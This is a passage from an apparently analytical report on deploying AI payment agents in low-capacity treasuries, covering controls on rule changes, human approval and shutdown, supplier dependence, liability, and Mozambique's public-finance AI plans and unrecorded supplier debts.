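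The proposal needs a separate control over changes to the rules. The central bank could hold its own copy of the limits and the supplier register and accept a change only after an officer outside the treasury had approved it. A three-day delay before any change took effect would give that officer time to ask questions. The bank would also have to be willing to refuse payments, which Malawi's central bank was not.

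The note also recommends human approval for large or risky payments, but warns that approval is not enough when many problems arrive at once. It calls for ways to stop an agent quickly, with control shared among several institutions because a single switch could become a target. In a treasury, an insider might want to switch the agent off. If the agent is the only thing flagging suspicious payments, stopping it should also hold the payments.

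### Foreign suppliers and wrong payments

Most low-capacity states would rent the language model behind an agent from a foreign company, adding to the dependence on contractors that many already have for their IFMIS. If reviewing each of the 4,880 flagged payments cost as much as one attempt in the accounting test described earlier, the yearly bill would be about $26,000 with Muse Spark 1.1 or $158,000 with Claude Fable 5. The ministry would probably pay in dollars, so the bill would rise if its own currency fell.

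Outages would do more harm as staff lost practice in processing payments manually. A treasury with 200,000 payments a year handles about 900 a working day, so a five-day failure would leave 4,500 vouchers for clerks who may not have prepared one by hand for two years. Practising the manual process for a day each quarter would be a small burden by comparison. A supplier can also withdraw an old model, and the ministry would then have to repeat its tests on the replacement.

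A ministry can leave a supplier more easily if it owns the agent's instructions and logs, the rules around the agent, and a set of old vouchers with known answers, so that it can start again. Long and colleagues add that governments need specialists in IT procurement and contract management, who are scarce where IFMIS contractors already know more than the ministry. A model that the government can download and run itself would reduce dependence on the supplier and keep bank details and tax records in the country, but the government would then need the computers, electricity and engineers to run it.

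Data sent abroad also come under another country's laws. A payment agent would handle suppliers' bank details and perhaps the salaries of soldiers and police. A contract can forbid the AI supplier from keeping the data or training on them, but a ministry without a data protection authority would find it hard to check whether the supplier complied.

If the agent pays the wrong account, the ministry will usually still owe the genuine supplier. Davidovic and Tourpe find that the law is unclear about who bears the loss. It may depend on whether the agent stayed within its authority, and product liability rules were not written for software whose behaviour changes after delivery. Software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability at about a year's fees, so a ministry that paid $30,000 a year for an agent and lost $2 million through it might recover only $30,000.

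Someone in government must still be accountable for payments that involve an agent. Since 2019, South Africa's auditor-general has been able to make a senior official personally repay certain losses. Such a rule gives officials a reason to supervise an agent, but it is fair only if they can see what the agent is doing, refuse its proposals and switch it off. Otherwise, the most junior person who clicked "confirm" is likely to be blamed.

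### Mozambique's plans

Mozambique now faces these decisions. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Mozambique to Bring AI Into Public Finance Management Under 2026–2035 Strategy* that the government plans to introduce AI into public finance under a newly approved strategy. Observador's *Governo moçambicano quer inteligência artificial a ajudar gestão das finanças do Estado* (2026) describes a separate digital plan for 2026–2030 that aims to make financial processes more automated, transparent and integrated. The government had already announced AI tools for its tax authorities as part of a drive to raise revenue by 2028 (Lusa, *Government to cut tax breaks, tax informal economy, use AI*, 2025). These are still plans, and the main detail to watch is how much authority any AI would have.

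Mozambique's records are in poor condition. According to allAfrica's *Government Announces Plan to Pay Its 81.3 Billion Meticais Debt to Suppliers* (2026), the finance minister, Carla Louveira, announced a plan in October to pay suppliers an estimated 81.3 billion meticais (about $1.27 billion). The government had recorded only 38.9 billion of this as unpaid spending, and it allowed 90 days to validate the old debts. An agent that relied on the recorded figure would miss more than half of the estimated debt. If it had authority to pay, it might settle false claims or leave genuine ones unpaid.

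The validation would be a good use for an agent with read-only access. It could collect the invoices, match them to contracts, find duplicates and list the claims with no proof of delivery. Officials would still have to visit clinics and building sites, and businesses that have waited years for payment would want to know why software had ranked their claims last.

Other government bodies keep data that the treasury cannot easily use. A minister cited fragmented digital systems and poor links between institutions as obstacles (Lusa, 2025). Officials deliberately created the worst gap in Mozambique's recent history in 2013 and 2014, when they guaranteed about $2 billion in loans to state-owned companies and hid much of the debt from parliament and the IMF. An agent reading the treasury's ledger would not have found the hidden debt.

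Mozambique's auditor, the Administrative Tribunal, could confirm that only $24.6 million had reached the state budget, about $9 million less than expected, and told the government to reorganise its accounts and present the figures again (allAfrica's *Chapo Discusses Budget Support With World Bank*). The tribunal could find that shortfall by comparing two totals, but to test an AI agent's decisions it would need access to the agent's logs and instructions. The government could require that access in the contract before buying an agent.

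Staff to review the flags may be harder to find. The 2025 budget allowed one new civil servant for every three who left, Lusa reported, so hiring the three reviewers in the earlier example would require nine departures. The government also expects its wage bill to fall to 10.7 per cent of GDP by 2029, according to RTP's *Moçambique prevê cortar massa salarial do Estado para 10,7% do PIB* (2026). Economic growth, which the government forecasts at 9.5 per cent that year, could account for part of that fall, but if growth is slower, the pressure on posts will increase.

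In early December, Mozambique's government was also still preparing a national AI strategy for 2027–2031, and its data protection law was only a proposal, according to allAfrica's *Government Views Citizen-Centred Digitalization Crucial for Social Transformation* (2026). A new agency will coordinate the digital reforms and create a single government database, iAfrica reports, but it sits under the communications ministry, so it would not be an independent check on the government's own systems. Slides from a Swiss-supported IMF project on the country's public finances list the finance strategy among the opportunities and call the remaining challenges "enormous". Before the data protection law passes, the government could settle the old debts and decide who may change the supplier register.
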